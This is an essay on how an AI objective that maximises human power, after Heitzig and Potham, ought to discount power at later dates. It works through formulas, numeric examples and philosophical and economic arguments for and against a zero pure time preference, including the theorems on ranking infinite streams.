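# Choosing a discount rate for future human power in AI objectives

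## What it means to discount human power

Discounting means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes. Governments do it when they compare the cost of building a railway now with the benefits to passengers over decades. An AI system that plans ahead needs a similar rule, because its actions have effects at different times and it must combine them into one score to choose between actions. In most systems, the score adds up rewards that the designers attach to particular outcomes. Some researchers propose that an AI should instead work to raise human power, meaning people's ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, whatever their actual goals are. An AI with this objective must weigh the power people hold this year against the power they or their descendants could hold in fifty years. The discount rate determines how much less the later power counts. Omitting it amounts to a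 rate of zero, which gives power the same weight at every date.

### Why aim at power at all

The more familiar plan is to have the AI find out what a person wants and then help them get it. In an assistance game, a standard formal model of this plan, the machine starts out unsure of the person's goals and infers them from what the person does. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is hard because people act poorly by the standard of their own stated goals, may not know what their goals are, and change their minds. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) adds that preferences are non-identifiable, meaning that different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour equally well. More observation does not always settle which set is right.

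Asking people what they like has a different weakness. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with the chatbot Claude, found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to exchanges with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to the average exchange. This may reflect a flaw in relying on short-term approval, or many people may really wish to defer. In either case, an AI that learns from approval will not reliably protect people's power.

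An alternative is for a machine to help without guessing the person's goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed that a robot should increase a person's control over their surroundings, for instance by opening several doors when it does not know which one the person wants to use. They drew on empowerment, a quantity from information theory that measures how strongly an agent's actions can determine later states of the world. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to a coding assistant. They trained it to write the predictable stretches of a program and to stop where the next words become hard to predict, because the programmer has a decision to make there. In a trial, 18 people preferred this assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time. This is decent evidence that a machine can be useful without knowing the goal,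 but the trial was small and tested only suggestions that a programmer accepts or rejects on the spot, so it has no bearing on what happens when a machine's plans run for decades.

### Measuring power in bits

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure power by counting goals, where a goal is any set of world states that a person might want to bring about. Someone who can attain any one of k goals for certain has log₂ k bits of power, so a single possible outcome gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit, eight give 3 bits, and 1,024 give 10 bits. Each further bit doubles the number of goals. Because the measure is logarithmic, the bits from independent choices add up. A person who can choose among 4 jobs (2 bits) and, separately, among 8 towns (3 bits) has 32 combinations, or 5 bits.

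Most goals are uncertain, so the full measure raises each goal's chance of success to a power ζ, adds up the results and takes the logarithm of the sum. Heitzig and Potham favour ζ = 2, which rewards reliability. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. A person who can choose between two coin tosses can reach each of four possible results with probability ½, and so has log₂(4 × (½)²) = 0 bits. The measure also multiplies each chance by a factor γ_h for every step the goal takes to attain. This human discount factor differs from γ_r, the factor by which the AI discounts the power people will hold later.

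A system that acts among many people needs a broader target than one person's power. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built simple grid worlds in which an assistant moves boxes to raise one user's empowerment while a bystander pursues their own targets. In 27% to 96% of the generated worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

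Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's power at a given moment into one number, the aggregate power P:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum runs over all people, I is each person's power in bits, and ξ sets how much extra weight the measure gives to those who have little. With ξ = 1, the value in their 2025 paper, two people with 2 bits each contribute 1/4 each, so the sum is 1/2 and P is 1 bit. Shifting one bit from one of them to the other raises the sum to 1/8 + 1/2 = 5/8, so P falls to 0.68 bits. The measure gives especially heavy weight to a person's last bit. Losing it raises that person's term from 1/2 to 1, and giving more power to one other person who also has a single bit can never make up for this, because that person's term always falls by less than 1/2. Unlike a total, P falls when a second person with the same power as the first is added, so it works best for comparing situations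 that contain the same people.

### The objective over time

What remains is to combine the values of P at different dates. In the simplest case the AI knows exactly what will follow from its actions, and the long-term power L that it tries to raise is

L = −log₂ Σ γ_r^t · 2^(−ηP_t)

where t counts steps into the future, starting from 0 for the present, and P_t is aggregate power at step t. (The general version averages over uncertain futures and has one more parameter, for aversion to uncertainty.)

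The term 2^(−ηP_t) measures how powerless people are at step t. It is large when P_t is low and shrinks towards zero as P_t grows. The parameter η, the intertemporal inequality aversion, sets how fast it shrinks; with η = 1, each extra bit of power halves it. The factor γ_r^t gives later steps less weight. Heitzig and Potham derive a γ_r strictly between 0 and 1 from a set of axioms, one of which requires impatience. The formula sums the discounted powerlessness over all steps, and the logarithm converts the total back into bits. The minus sign makes L higher when powerlessness is lower.

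Consider three paths, each lasting three periods and each containing six bits in total. Power rises along one (1, 2, 3), stays level along another (2, 2, 2) and falls along the last (3, 2, 1). Set η = 1 and γ_r = 0.9. For the rising path the periods contribute

- 1 × 2⁻¹ = 0.5
- 0.9 × 2⁻² = 0.225
- 0.81 × 2⁻³ = 0.101

The sum is 0.826, and L = −log₂ 0.826 = 0.28. The same arithmetic for the other paths, and for a much lower factor of 0.5, gives these values:

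| Path (bits per period) | L with γ_r = 0.9 | L with γ_r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising: 1, 2, 3 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Steady: 2, 2, 2 | 0.56 | 1.19 |
| Falling: 3, 2, 1 | 0.41 | 1.42 |

Only the order within a column matters. With γ_r = 0.9 the steady path ranks first because η gives a period of scarcity more weight than a period of plenty. The falling path beats the rising one only because of γ_r, since the two contain the same numbers in reverse order. With γ_r = 0.5 the falling path ranks first. Compared with the steady path, it subtracts 1/8 from powerlessness in the first period and adds ¼γ_r² in the third. With the same people and options, changing the AI's discount factor alone therefore reverses the order of these two paths at γ_r² = ½, or γ_r ≈ 0.71.

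L can mislead when paths differ in length, because every added period, even a good one, adds a positive term to the sum and so lowers L. Adding a fourth period at 2 bits lowers L for the steady path from 0.56 to 0.22, although nobody has lost anything. In effect, the formula treats a missing period like a period of unlimited power. Comparisons therefore make sense only between paths of equal length or between paths that never end. For an endless path at constant power, the sum is 2^(−ηP)/(1 − γ_r). Heitzig and Potham suggest using this as a floor, so that the AI may take an action only if the expected future is at least as good as today's aggregate power continuing forever.

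### Factors, rates and half-lives

The same amount of discounting can appear in several forms. The discount factor γ_r is what the weight shrinks by at each step. The discount rate is the speed of that shrinking, −ln γ_r, and it carries the name pure rate, or δ, when γ_r reflects time alone. (Economists often use the closely related r in γ = 1/(1 + r). For small rates the two nearly coincide.) The half-life, ln 2 divided by the rate, is the time the weight takes to fall by half. Finally, the horizon 1/(1 − γ_r) is what all the weights 1 + γ_r + γ_r² + … add up to. For steps of one year:

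| Yearly factor | Rate per year | Half-life | Horizon | Weight after a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.5% | about 7 years | 10 years | 0.00003 |
| 0.99 | 1.0% | about 69 years | 100 years | 0.37 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | about 693 years | 1,000 years | 0.90 |

A horizon of 100 years means that the whole future weighs 100 times as much as the current year. Years beyond the hundredth still count, and hold 37% of that weight. In training, the assistant built by Myers and colleagues measures a person's influence on a state a random number of steps ahead, and the average of that number is also the horizon, 1/(1 − γ).

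Small differences between yearly discount factors close to 1 have large effects over centuries. Power held 500 years from now has a weight of 0.007 at a factor of 0.99 and 0.61 at 0.999, about ninety times as much. Because the factor is the same at every step, the relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so an AI that prefers one plan to another today will not reverse that preference tomorrow merely because a day has passed.

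The length of a time step matters as much as the discount factor. In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham tested their approach in a small grid world where a locked door blocks a simulated human. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. They set both γ_h and γ_r to 0.99 per step to make the robot farsighted, and the resulting half-life of 69 moves is long in a small grid. But if a designer copies that factor to a real-world robot with one-second steps, the half-life is only 69 seconds, and power ten minutes away has a weight of 0.002. To discount by 1% a year, that robot would need a factor of about 0.99999999968 per second.

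### Three reasons for a lower weight

Later power can count for less because of time alone, because it may never arrive, or because people will already have plenty of power by then. In everyday use, "discount rate" covers all three. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a later outcome, and "time preference" only for the preference for having a benefit sooner. They credit the economist Irving Fisher with a way to isolate time preference, which is to look at how someone trades consumption this year against consumption next year when they consume the same amount in both. The corresponding test for an AI is to compare the weight it gives one extra bit of power at two dates, with both bits certain to arrive and people equally powerful at both dates. Any difference in weight is pure time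 preference.

HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), British government guidance on public spending, builds a yearly rate of 3.5% from three parts: 0.5% for pure time preference, 1% for catastrophic risk and 2% for the wealth effect, the expectation that people will be richer and so will gain less from an extra pound. At 3.5% the weight of a benefit halves in about 20 years; at 0.5% it would take 139 years. For effects on health, the Treasury drops the wealth effect and uses 1.5%, on the grounds that a year of life does not lose value as incomes rise. By choosing a positive η, Heitzig and Potham treat power more like money than like health.

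In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended lowering the 3.5% rate to 3%. The government announced that cut in September, as the American radio station WDEZ reported. Freeman and Groom also recommend that the discount rate account only for a benefit's date and risk, and that other adjustments go into the estimate of the benefit itself. Similar caution seems sensible for γ_r, because the objective already accounts for abundance through η and can account for risk by averaging over possible futures. A designer who also includes these in γ_r counts them twice.

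In the earlier example of a rising path, going from 1 bit to 2 in the first period removes 0.25 from the sum, while going from 3 bits to 4 in the third removes 0.051, about a fifth as much. Time contributes a factor of 0.81 to this difference and abundance a factor of 0.25. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the later bit never arrives, its weight relative to the earlier bit falls to 0.81 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.18. Because the factors multiply, the corresponding rates add. Over the two steps, the rates per step are 0.105 for time, 0.693 for abundance and 0.053 for risk, which give an effective discount rate of 0.851. Most of what looks like impatience in this case therefore comes from abundance rather than time.

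The parts of a discount rate also respond to different facts. Suppose two designers both choose a yearly factor of 0.99, one out of pure time preference and the other to allow for a 1% yearly risk of human extinction. If the risk later falls to 0.1%, the second designer should move to 0.999, which makes the half-life ten times longer, but the first has no reason to change the factor.

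## The case for weighing human power equally at every date

A designer who sets γ_r below 1 to allow for extinction can cite evidence about that risk. Pure time preference needs a different kind of reason, and many moral philosophers think no good one exists. On their view, the pure rate δ should be zero, and γ_r should be exactly 1 unless it accounts for something else, such as the risk of extinction.

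### Date and place

The argument goes back at least to the utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who claimed that "the time at which a man exists cannot affect the value of his happiness" (quoted in Lauwers 2014, *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*). Sidgwick had in mind a universal standpoint, one that belongs to nobody in particular. From that standpoint, a person's birth date, like their address, helps predict some things about their life but gives no reason to count them for less.

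If an AI multiplied the weight it gave people's power by 0.99 for every 100 kilometres between them and its data centre, someone 10,000 kilometres away would get a weight of 0.37. Few people would accept this as a neutral technical setting. A yearly factor of 0.99 gives the same weight to someone living a century from now. Anyone who accepts the second rule and rejects the first has to name a morally relevant difference between time and distance. The differences usually proposed, such as the chance that events far in the future never happen, are not about time itself.

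In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey called the discounting of later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to a weak imagination. Yet Beard and Kaczmarek recount in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that he still allowed for time preference in some of his formulas, because actual savers have it. He also wrote elsewhere that he saw both space and time in perspective, so that the eventual cooling of the world had almost no present value. This outlook treats time and space alike. It may be harmless as a private view, but a public objective that gave people less weight the more distant they were would be hard to defend.

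Hammond and Stern (2018) also support equal treatment, but with a different argument. They use a version of the original position, a thought experiment in which people choose a rule for society without knowing who in it they will be. They extend it to populations of variable and uncertain size. Because the people choosing might be born in any century, they have no motive to favour this one.

Heitzig and Potham already accept this kind of reasoning for people alive at the same time. Their anonymity axiom makes P depend only on how many people have each level of power, not on who they are. In the earlier example of two people with 1 bit and 3 bits, P is 0.68 bits whichever of them has 1 bit. Suppose the two people instead live in successive generations, 30 years apart, and each generation is one period. With η = 1 and γ_r = 1, L is again 0.68 in either order. With a yearly factor of 0.99, L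 is 1.01 if the later person is the weaker one and 0.76 if the earlier person is. The AI would therefore choose to make the later generation the weaker one.

Heitzig and Potham give up anonymity at this point simply by including impatience in a list of axioms that they describe as mostly standard. Some of the appeal of impatience may come from failing to distinguish two effects of γ_r, which lowers the weight of later years in the lives of people now alive and also lowers the weight of people not yet born. A person may accept a discount on their own later power, as borrowers in effect do, but nobody can accept one on behalf of a stranger born in 2150.

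Heitzig and Potham sketch an alternative objective that could separate these cases. It first combines each person's power over their lifetime, using a personal discount factor that could reflect life expectancy, and then combines the results across people. As written, the personal discounting still starts from the present date. If it started at each person's birth, two identical lives would count equally even if they were centuries apart. Their main objective combines people first for pragmatic reasons, such as providing a measure of aggregate power at each moment, which helps in comparing generations. None of those reasons implies that later people matter less.

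Even Beard and Kaczmarek, who defend a positive rate, call it absurd to think that present wellbeing is worth more in itself than later wellbeing. They argue that people can have reasons to care less about later wellbeing, much as parents care more about their own children. Mogensen, in *The only ethical argument for positive delta*, likewise suggests that philosophers may agree on a zero rate only because they overlook partiality towards one's own generation.

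### Reasons that merely accompany time

Parfit (1983), in *Energy policy and the further future*, asks how much weight to give to the remote effects of present choices, such as accidental deaths from escaped radiation. He holds that remoteness in time is morally neutral, but that it tends to coincide with lower probability, lost opportunities to invest, and greater wealth, which do matter. Because these correlations are imperfect, a uniform yearly discount rate gives wrong answers wherever they fail, so the calculation should account for each consideration separately.

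Uncertainty is the easiest reason for discounting to separate from time itself. Forecasts often get less accurate further into the future, but some distant effects are quite predictable, such as how long radioactive waste stays dangerous. A constant discount rate reduces the weight of a near-certain loss of human power in 2200 by the same proportion as a speculative loss in that year. Parfit proposes adjusting for how likely an event is, whatever its date, and an AI that averages over possible futures already does this.

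The argument from investment is that money available now can earn a return, so a later benefit costs less to provide. Parfit accepts this for capital that someone can reinvest and rejects it for goods such as health or a clean environment. Power seems to include both kinds of good. A child who learns to read can use the skill to learn others, so early power may grow. A year in prison takes away freedom of movement, which nobody can reinvest. Where power does grow, the AI's forecast of P at later dates should already include the growth, so a discount would count it twice.

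Later people may be richer on average, but Parfit objects to discounting for this reason, because some of them will be no better off than people now and it is wrong to discount these people merely because their contemporaries do well. The power objective can respect this objection if it handles abundance through P and η. Suppose that in some future period nine people have 10 bits each and a tenth person has none. The average is 9 bits, but with ξ = 1 the sum inside P is 9/1,024 + 1, so P is about −0.01 bits and the period keeps a high weight. A lower γ_r would reduce the tenth person's weight along with everyone else's. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the rich of the future, rather than people today, should carry the main burden of helping the future poor. This seems fair where the future rich can still help, but it is a weak reply when the loss is irreversible.

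Parfit returned to the subject in 1992 in *Against the Social Discount Rate*, written with the economist Tyler Cowen. They imagine a young person who must die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a death today would have counted about a billionth as much as a death in Cleopatra's time. Only the passage of time is left to justify so small a weight, because the good reasons for discounting do not apply. The example stipulates that the death will happen, nobody can reinvest a life, and wealth would not compensate the victim for dying.

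### From welfare to power

Sidgwick and Ramsey wrote about happiness and enjoyment, which are good in themselves. Power is mostly a means, so the argument may not fully apply to it.

The case for equal weighting applies rather well to human power in one respect. People sometimes discount the future because they do not know what later generations will want, but an objective that counts attainable goals does not depend on this. Uncertainty about what will be possible in 2200 remains a problem, though it should be accounted for in the forecast rather than the discount rate.

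An early tool is worth more than a late one because its owner can use it now or keep it for later. This is the objection from means, but it doesn't require a discount, because the objective counts power at every date. A skill acquired this year that lasts forty years raises P in all forty, while one acquired thirty years from now raises P in only ten of them. The earlier skill therefore counts for more even with γ_r = 1. The objection would apply to an objective that counted only the power newly gained in each period.

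Power also differs from happiness in that later people's power can reduce that of earlier people. If people today want a forest to be standing in 300 years, they have less power over that goal the freer their successors are to cut it down. Heitzig and Potham's measure already includes this conflict, because it lowers the chance of success that enters the earlier people's own power. The conflict is therefore no further reason to favour earlier people. The measure also gives little weight to such distant goals. With a yearly γ_h of 0.99 and ζ = 2, a goal 300 years away adds at most 0.0024 times as much as a goal attained at once. A designer who thinks that people deserve more control over their legacy should raise γ_h, which governs delayed goals, and has no reason to lower γ_r.

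The reverse conflict seems more serious, because earlier people can close options for later people but not the other way around. Suppose an AI helps a town to store radioactive waste. If the town may seal the waste permanently, it has 8 possible sites (3 bits), but people in some later year T will have no choice about it (0 bits). If the waste must stay retrievable, the town has only 4 sites (2 bits), but people in year T also have 4 options (2 bits). If we ignore all other years and all other power, set η = 1, and give year T the weight w, sealing gives a sum of 1/8 + w and keeping the waste retrievable gives 1/4 + w/4. The retrievable sum is smaller, and so better, whenever w is above 1/6. With γ_r = 1 this holds however distant T is. With a yearly factor of 0.99, the AI prefers sealing once T is more than about 178 years away.

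Equal weighting has some support for power that it lacks for happiness, because later power is partly the ability to correct mistakes made now, including the AI's, and a mistake may take a long time to show. This support is not decisive, since any weight above 1/6 protects the choice in this example, and someone could argue that a few errors are better left alone.

### Endless futures

The main difficulty with a zero rate is mathematical, because the total can be infinite if the future never ends. With γ_r and η set to 1, each step adds 1/4 to the sum of powerlessness if people have 2 bits of power forever, and 1/8 if they have 3. Both sums are infinite, so L is −∞ either way, and an AI that compares only L has no reason to prefer the second future, even though people have more power at every date in it. The sum stays finite only if power grows without limit, and fast enough. Ramsey avoided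 an infinite total by adding up how far each year's enjoyment fell short of a maximum, which he called bliss. The formula for L already adds up shortfalls of this kind, with unlimited power in place of bliss, so his method gives no further help.

A better formula may exist, so economists have asked what any rule for ranking endless streams could achieve. Their answers center on two conditions. *Finite anonymity* requires that swapping the levels of any two generations leaves a stream equally good. *Strong Pareto* requires that one stream is better than another if at least one generation has more and none has less.

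Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, proved that these two conditions conflict with a third, continuity. In the form that Lauwers gives, the theorem states that no complete and transitive ranking of endless streams, with levels between 0 and 1, satisfies continuity, strong Pareto and finite anonymity. Continuity means roughly that small changes cannot overturn a ranking: if streams no better than A come as close as one likes to B, at all dates at once, then B is no better than A. Two streams of power, in bits, show the conflict:

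- A: 0; 1; ½, 1; ⅓, ⅔, 1; ¼, ½, ¾, 1; …
- B: 1; 1; ½, 1; ⅓, ⅔, 1; ¼, ½, ¾, 1; …

A and B differ only in the first period, where B has one bit more, so strong Pareto ranks B higher. A contains a block that rises in hundredths from 0.01 to 1. We can rearrange A by moving the block's final 1 to the first period, shifting the rest of the block along by one place, and putting the 0 from the first period at the start of the block. This takes finitely many exchanges, so by finite anonymity the new stream is exactly as good as A. It differs from B by only 0.01 bits in each of 100 periods. Using a block in thousandths reduces the difference to 0.001 bits per period, and finer blocks make it as small as we like. By continuity, B is then no better than A, which contradicts strong Pareto.

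Continuity is the most doubtful condition. The reordered stream is always one bit short of B in total, but this doesn't affect how close the two count as being, which depends only on the largest gap on any one date. Lauwers calls continuity axioms controversial for endless streams because each way of measuring distance gives a different axiom.

In 2003, however, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved an impossibility result that does not assume continuity. No function that assigns a real number to each endless stream can satisfy both strong Pareto and finite anonymity, as *The limit of discounted utilitarianism* (Jonsson and Voorneveld, 2018) explains. A counting argument shows why, using only two levels, 0 bits and 1 bit. All the fractions between 0 and 1 can be put in a list. Each real number r between 0 and 1 then defines a stream with 1 bit at step n if the nth fraction on the list is below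 r, and 0 bits otherwise. Changing one of the stream's 0s to a 1 produces an improved copy. Strong Pareto gives the copy a higher score, so for each r there is a gap between the two scores. The stream for any larger number s has infinitely many additional 1s. After at most one exchange of two entries, which finite anonymity requires to leave its score unchanged, it has at least as much as the improved copy for r at every step and more at some, so its score lies above the gap for r. The gaps therefore never overlap. But each gap must contain a fraction, and there are more real numbers r than fractions, so no such function exists.

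If an AI models an endless future and ranks actions by a single number such as L, that number cannot both treat all generations equally and rise with every improvement. Some complete rankings that don't rely on a single number satisfy both conditions, but Lauwers and the economist William Zame showed that none of them has an explicit description, so nobody could program one.

Discounting avoids the conflict by giving up anonymity. The economist Tjalling Koopmans derived a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 from five axioms on infinite streams, none of which mentions impatience. He called the outcome "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin," though he admitted to an ethical preference for treating generations equally.

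Lauwers gives an example that suggests this verdict is too lenient. If every generation cuts a forest sparingly, each can have a welfare of 0.25 forever. Alternatively, n generations can accept 0.1 so that the next n can cut at full capacity and have 1, after which the forest is gone and everyone has 0. For any discount factor close to 1, some n makes the second plan better, with a discounted average welfare of about 0.30 compared with 0.25. A lower discount rate only postpones the loss, since the best n rises from about 79 with a factor of 0.99 per generation to about 798 with 0.999.

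### What the alternatives cost

One could stop counting at a fixed date. Every sum is then finite and every generation before that date counts equally, but later generations count for nothing, which breaks anonymity more sharply than discounting does. The choice of date can also decide the result. Again with η = 1, the stream 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, … is ahead of 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … if the count stops after an odd number of periods and behind if it stops after an even number.

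The overtaking criterion avoids choosing a date. It ranks one stream at least as high as another if, from some point on, the first stream's running total is never lower than the second's. It therefore ranks three bits forever above two bits forever, as it should. For the pair mentioned earlier, the stream with the higher running total changes at every step, so the criterion gives no ranking. It also ranks 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …, although swapping each 1 in the first stream with the 0 after it produces the second. In *Infinity in ethics*, Vallentyne (2001) uses a similar pair to argue that theories which add up value cannot respect both dominance and complete neutrality between positions in an endless series. In *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams*, Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero (2007) prove that no real-valued function preserves the overtaking ranking,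 so an AI using the criterion would have to compare plans in pairs and would sometimes get no answer.

A long-run average gives a number whenever it converges, and it gives the two alternating streams the same value. But no finite stretch of an endless future affects the average. A million years at 0 bits followed by 2 bits forever has the same average as 2 bits from the start. The economist Graciela Chichilnisky calls this kind of fault "dictatorship of the future", and she calls the corresponding fault of discounting "dictatorship of the present".

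As a compromise, Jonsson and Voorneveld propose discounting and then letting the discount factor approach 1. One stream is at least as good as another if its discounted lead does not stay below zero in the limit. With η = 1, L is exactly 1 bit higher at 3 bits forever than at 2 bits forever for every γ_r below 1. Both values fall towards −∞ as γ_r approaches 1, but the gap between them stays the same, so the limit ranks the two streams where the undiscounted sum cannot. Their criterion satisfies strong Pareto and finite anonymity. It ranks more pairs than overtaking does but still leaves some unranked, and by Basu and Mitra's theorem no single score can represent it.

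| Rule (η = 1) | 3, 3, 3, … against 2, 2, 2, … | 1, 0, 1, 0, … against 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 2, 0, 1, 0, 1, … against 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, … |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted L | both −∞ | both −∞ | both −∞ |
| Overtaking | first | first | no ranking |
| Long-run average | first | equal | equal |
| Limit of discounting | first | first | equal |
| γ_r = 0.99 | first | first | first, very narrowly |

The limit of discounting looks like the best of these guides for a designer who believes the pure rate should be zero and has to allow for an endless future. In practice, the designer could test whether the AI's choice stays the same as γ_r approaches 1.

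### A finite model

None of this forces Heitzig and Potham to discount. For simplicity, they assume that the AI's model of the world has finitely many states and never returns to a state it has left, so every path ends and L is finite even with γ_r = 1. Only their impatience axiom requires γ_r to be below 1, and their other axioms about time require only that it be positive. Under the impatience axiom, swapping the power of the first two periods so that the larger amount comes first always improves a path. If indifference to this swap replaces impatience, the same derivation gives γ_r = 1. Koopmans derived impatience for endless streams, whereas Heitzig and Potham assume it.

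Setting γ_r to 1 would still require two changes to the objective. L falls with every added period, and discounting limits how far it falls. At a constant 2 bits, with η = 1, L is lower for a 1,000-year path than for a 100-year path by 0.7 bits when γ_r is 0.99 and by 3.3 bits when γ_r is 1. An AI that did not discount would therefore have a stronger incentive to prefer the shorter future. The designer could remove this incentive by running all paths to a common end date and assigning a low value of P to every year after people are gone.

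The other repair concerns the proposed floor, which is today's power continuing forever. The sum for that benchmark grows without limit as γ_r approaches 1, so any finite future eventually passes, however bad it is. With P = 2 today, η = 1, γ_r = 0.9999 and 1,000 steps to go, the benchmark is 2,500. A future with 0 bits at every step adds up to only about 950, which is below the benchmark, so the AI could remove all choice without breaking the rule. The designer can restore the protection by comparing each future with today's power over the same number of steps. With γ_r = 1, the benchmark is then 250, and the powerless future fails because its sum is 1,000.

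## The case for a positive rate of pure time preference

An AI with a finite model of the world can use γ_r = 1 after modest repairs to its objective, so a lower value needs a separate justification. Defenders of a positive pure rate have looked for one in the axioms behind the formula for L, the partiality people may show towards their own generation, people's impatience about their own lives, and the limits of computation.

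### Impatience as an axiom

For a single path whose course is already settled, Heitzig and Potham derive the discounted sum from eight conditions, T1 to T8. T7 and T8 fix the exponential 2^(−ηP) and the logarithm. The other six determine how the weights of different dates relate:

- T1 ("momentism"): a path's score depends only on its sequence of values of P.
- T2: the score varies continuously with these values and rises whenever P rises at any date.
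- T3 (independence): if two paths have the same P at some date, that shared value has no effect on which path ranks higher.
- T4 (disempowerment focus): adding a final period in which everyone has unlimited power leaves the score unchanged.
- T5 (prefix independence): adding the same opening period to two paths does not change which ranks higher.
- T6 (impatience): if the second period has more power than the first, swapping the two raises the score.

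By a theorem of the economist Gérard Debreu, T1 to T3 imply that the score rises with a sum of separate contributions from each period. T4 makes these contributions the same in short and long paths. T4 is also why L treats a missing period like a period of unlimited power.

T5 requires the ranking of two paths to stay the same when both gain the same opening period. Suppose the first three periods have weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. On a two-period path, the AI trades power between the periods at the ratio w₂/w₁. Adding an opening period moves that trade one step later, where the ratio is w₃/w₂. The ranking stays the same in every case only if the two ratios are equal, so the weights must be 1, γ_r, γ_r² and so on. Weights of 1, 0.9 and 0.85 fail because the first ratio is 0.9 and the second is about 0.94. Heitzig and Potham rely on Koopmans (1960), *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, for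 the general version of this step. T2 then makes γ_r positive, since more power at any date has to raise the score.

Nothing so far puts γ_r below 1. A factor of 1.05, which would favour later power, satisfies T1 to T5 as well as 0.95 does. To see what T6 adds, take two levels of power, x and a higher level y, and write f for a period's contribution before weighting. Having y first and x second, instead of the reverse, changes the sum by

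f(y) + γ_r f(x) − f(x) − γ_r f(y) = (1 − γ_r)(f(y) − f(x)).

Since f rises with power, this is positive exactly when γ_r is below 1. T6 is therefore the conclusion stated for two periods. Anyone who doubts that γ_r should be below 1 will doubt T6 for the same reason, so the proof gives them no additional reason to accept the conclusion.

T6 might still have some independent support. Risk cannot provide it, because Heitzig and Potham first score settled paths and then average over uncertain futures, so T6 applies even when both levels of power are certain. Abundance cannot provide it either, because the effect of η on those levels does not depend on their order.

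Koopmans's own theorem looks more promising. It states that any ranking of endless streams that satisfies continuity and strong Pareto must show impatience. In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment* (1995), the economist Kenneth Arrow calls the theorem a "crushing answer" to the demand that all generations count equally.

The theorem depends on the future being infinite. Over finite paths, the undiscounted sum meets both conditions and shows no impatience. In a later paper for the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Koopmans described a way around the theorem, which he credited to Ramsey. It ranks only an "eligible" set of paths, chosen so that a neutral ranking exists and every path outside the set is clearly inferior. In a finite model, no path needs to be excluded.

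Arrow would probably not accept this escape, because he holds that a sound ranking should cover any physically possible set of options, however unrealistic. On this view, an AI's values shouldn't depend on whether its engineers gave it a finite model. That seems a fair demand, but even a tiny amount of discounting satisfies it. Koopmans's theorem rules out a discount factor of exactly 1 for endless streams but allows 0.9 and 0.999999999 equally, so it cannot justify any particular rate.

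### Sacrifice by early generations

Arrow's second argument concerns the sacrifices a zero rate would require. Suppose people have 3 bits of power, and a project would leave them with 0 bits for one period and then give them an extra 0.01 bits in every later period. With η = 1, the project adds 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 to powerlessness now and subtracts about 0.00086 in each later period. With γ_r = 1, the AI goes ahead if at least 1,014 later periods will benefit. With γ_r = 0.99, the discounted later gains total at most 0.086, so the AI refuses however long the future is.

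Such one-off projects are artificial, so Arrow also considers a model in which every generation can invest at a constant return. Ramsey had shown that without time preference each generation should save a share 1/θ of its income, where θ measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Published estimates put θ at 1.5 or less, so each generation should save at least two thirds of its income. Arrow finds that much saving unacceptable, concludes that the pure rate must be positive, and tentatively suggests about 1% a year.

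The power objective has a similar implication. If the number of goals people can attain is proportional to their resources c, then (with ξ = 1 and a fixed population of equals) 2^(−ηP) is proportional to c^(−η). This has the same form as Arrow's utility function with θ = 1 + η, so at η = 1 the AI's objective would favor every generation investing half its income.

That is a lot to ask, but a pure rate does little to reduce it. With a pure rate δ and a return α, the best share in this model is (1 − δ/α)/θ. If the return is 5%, Arrow's pure rate of 1% lowers his own figure only from 67% to 53%, and the share for η = 1 from 50% to 40%. Raising η from 1 to 3 with no pure discounting lowers the share from 50% to 25%. The model also overstates the benefits of saving because it assumes that capital never becomes less productive as it accumulates. If the complaint is that no generation should have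 to give up so much, an explicit floor under each generation's power would address it more directly than a discount rate.

### Partiality towards one's own generation

Arrow kept the intuition that all generations matter equally, but he thought that people also have obligations to themselves and that morality does not always require them to meet its impersonal demands in full. On this agent-relative view, what someone ought to do depends partly on who they are, so each generation would give its own welfare more weight than that of its successors.

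Mogensen bases a similar view on kinship. Common-sense morality lets people favour their children over strangers, and their later descendants too, but less strongly as the family tie weakens with each generation. This gives an individual no reason to discount most of the future population, since nearly everyone alive in 2150 will be a stranger whether they were born in 2080 or 2140. Mogensen therefore turns to humanity as a whole. In his example, two parents each have a child who is drowning, a stranger is drowning too, and the parents can save exactly two people by acting together. Neither parent has a reason to prefer the other's child to the stranger, but together they have most reason to save both children. In the same way, everyone now alive, acting together, may put the next generation first because it consists of their children.

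Whether this permission extends to an AI depends on whom the AI acts for. A lawyer who is not related to a client's family can still put that family first, because the client wants it. An AI that all living people had jointly commissioned might favour their children on the same grounds. Mogensen includes risks from artificial intelligence among the global problems to which his collective perspective applies, although he has in mind people's decisions about AI rather than an AI's own decisions.

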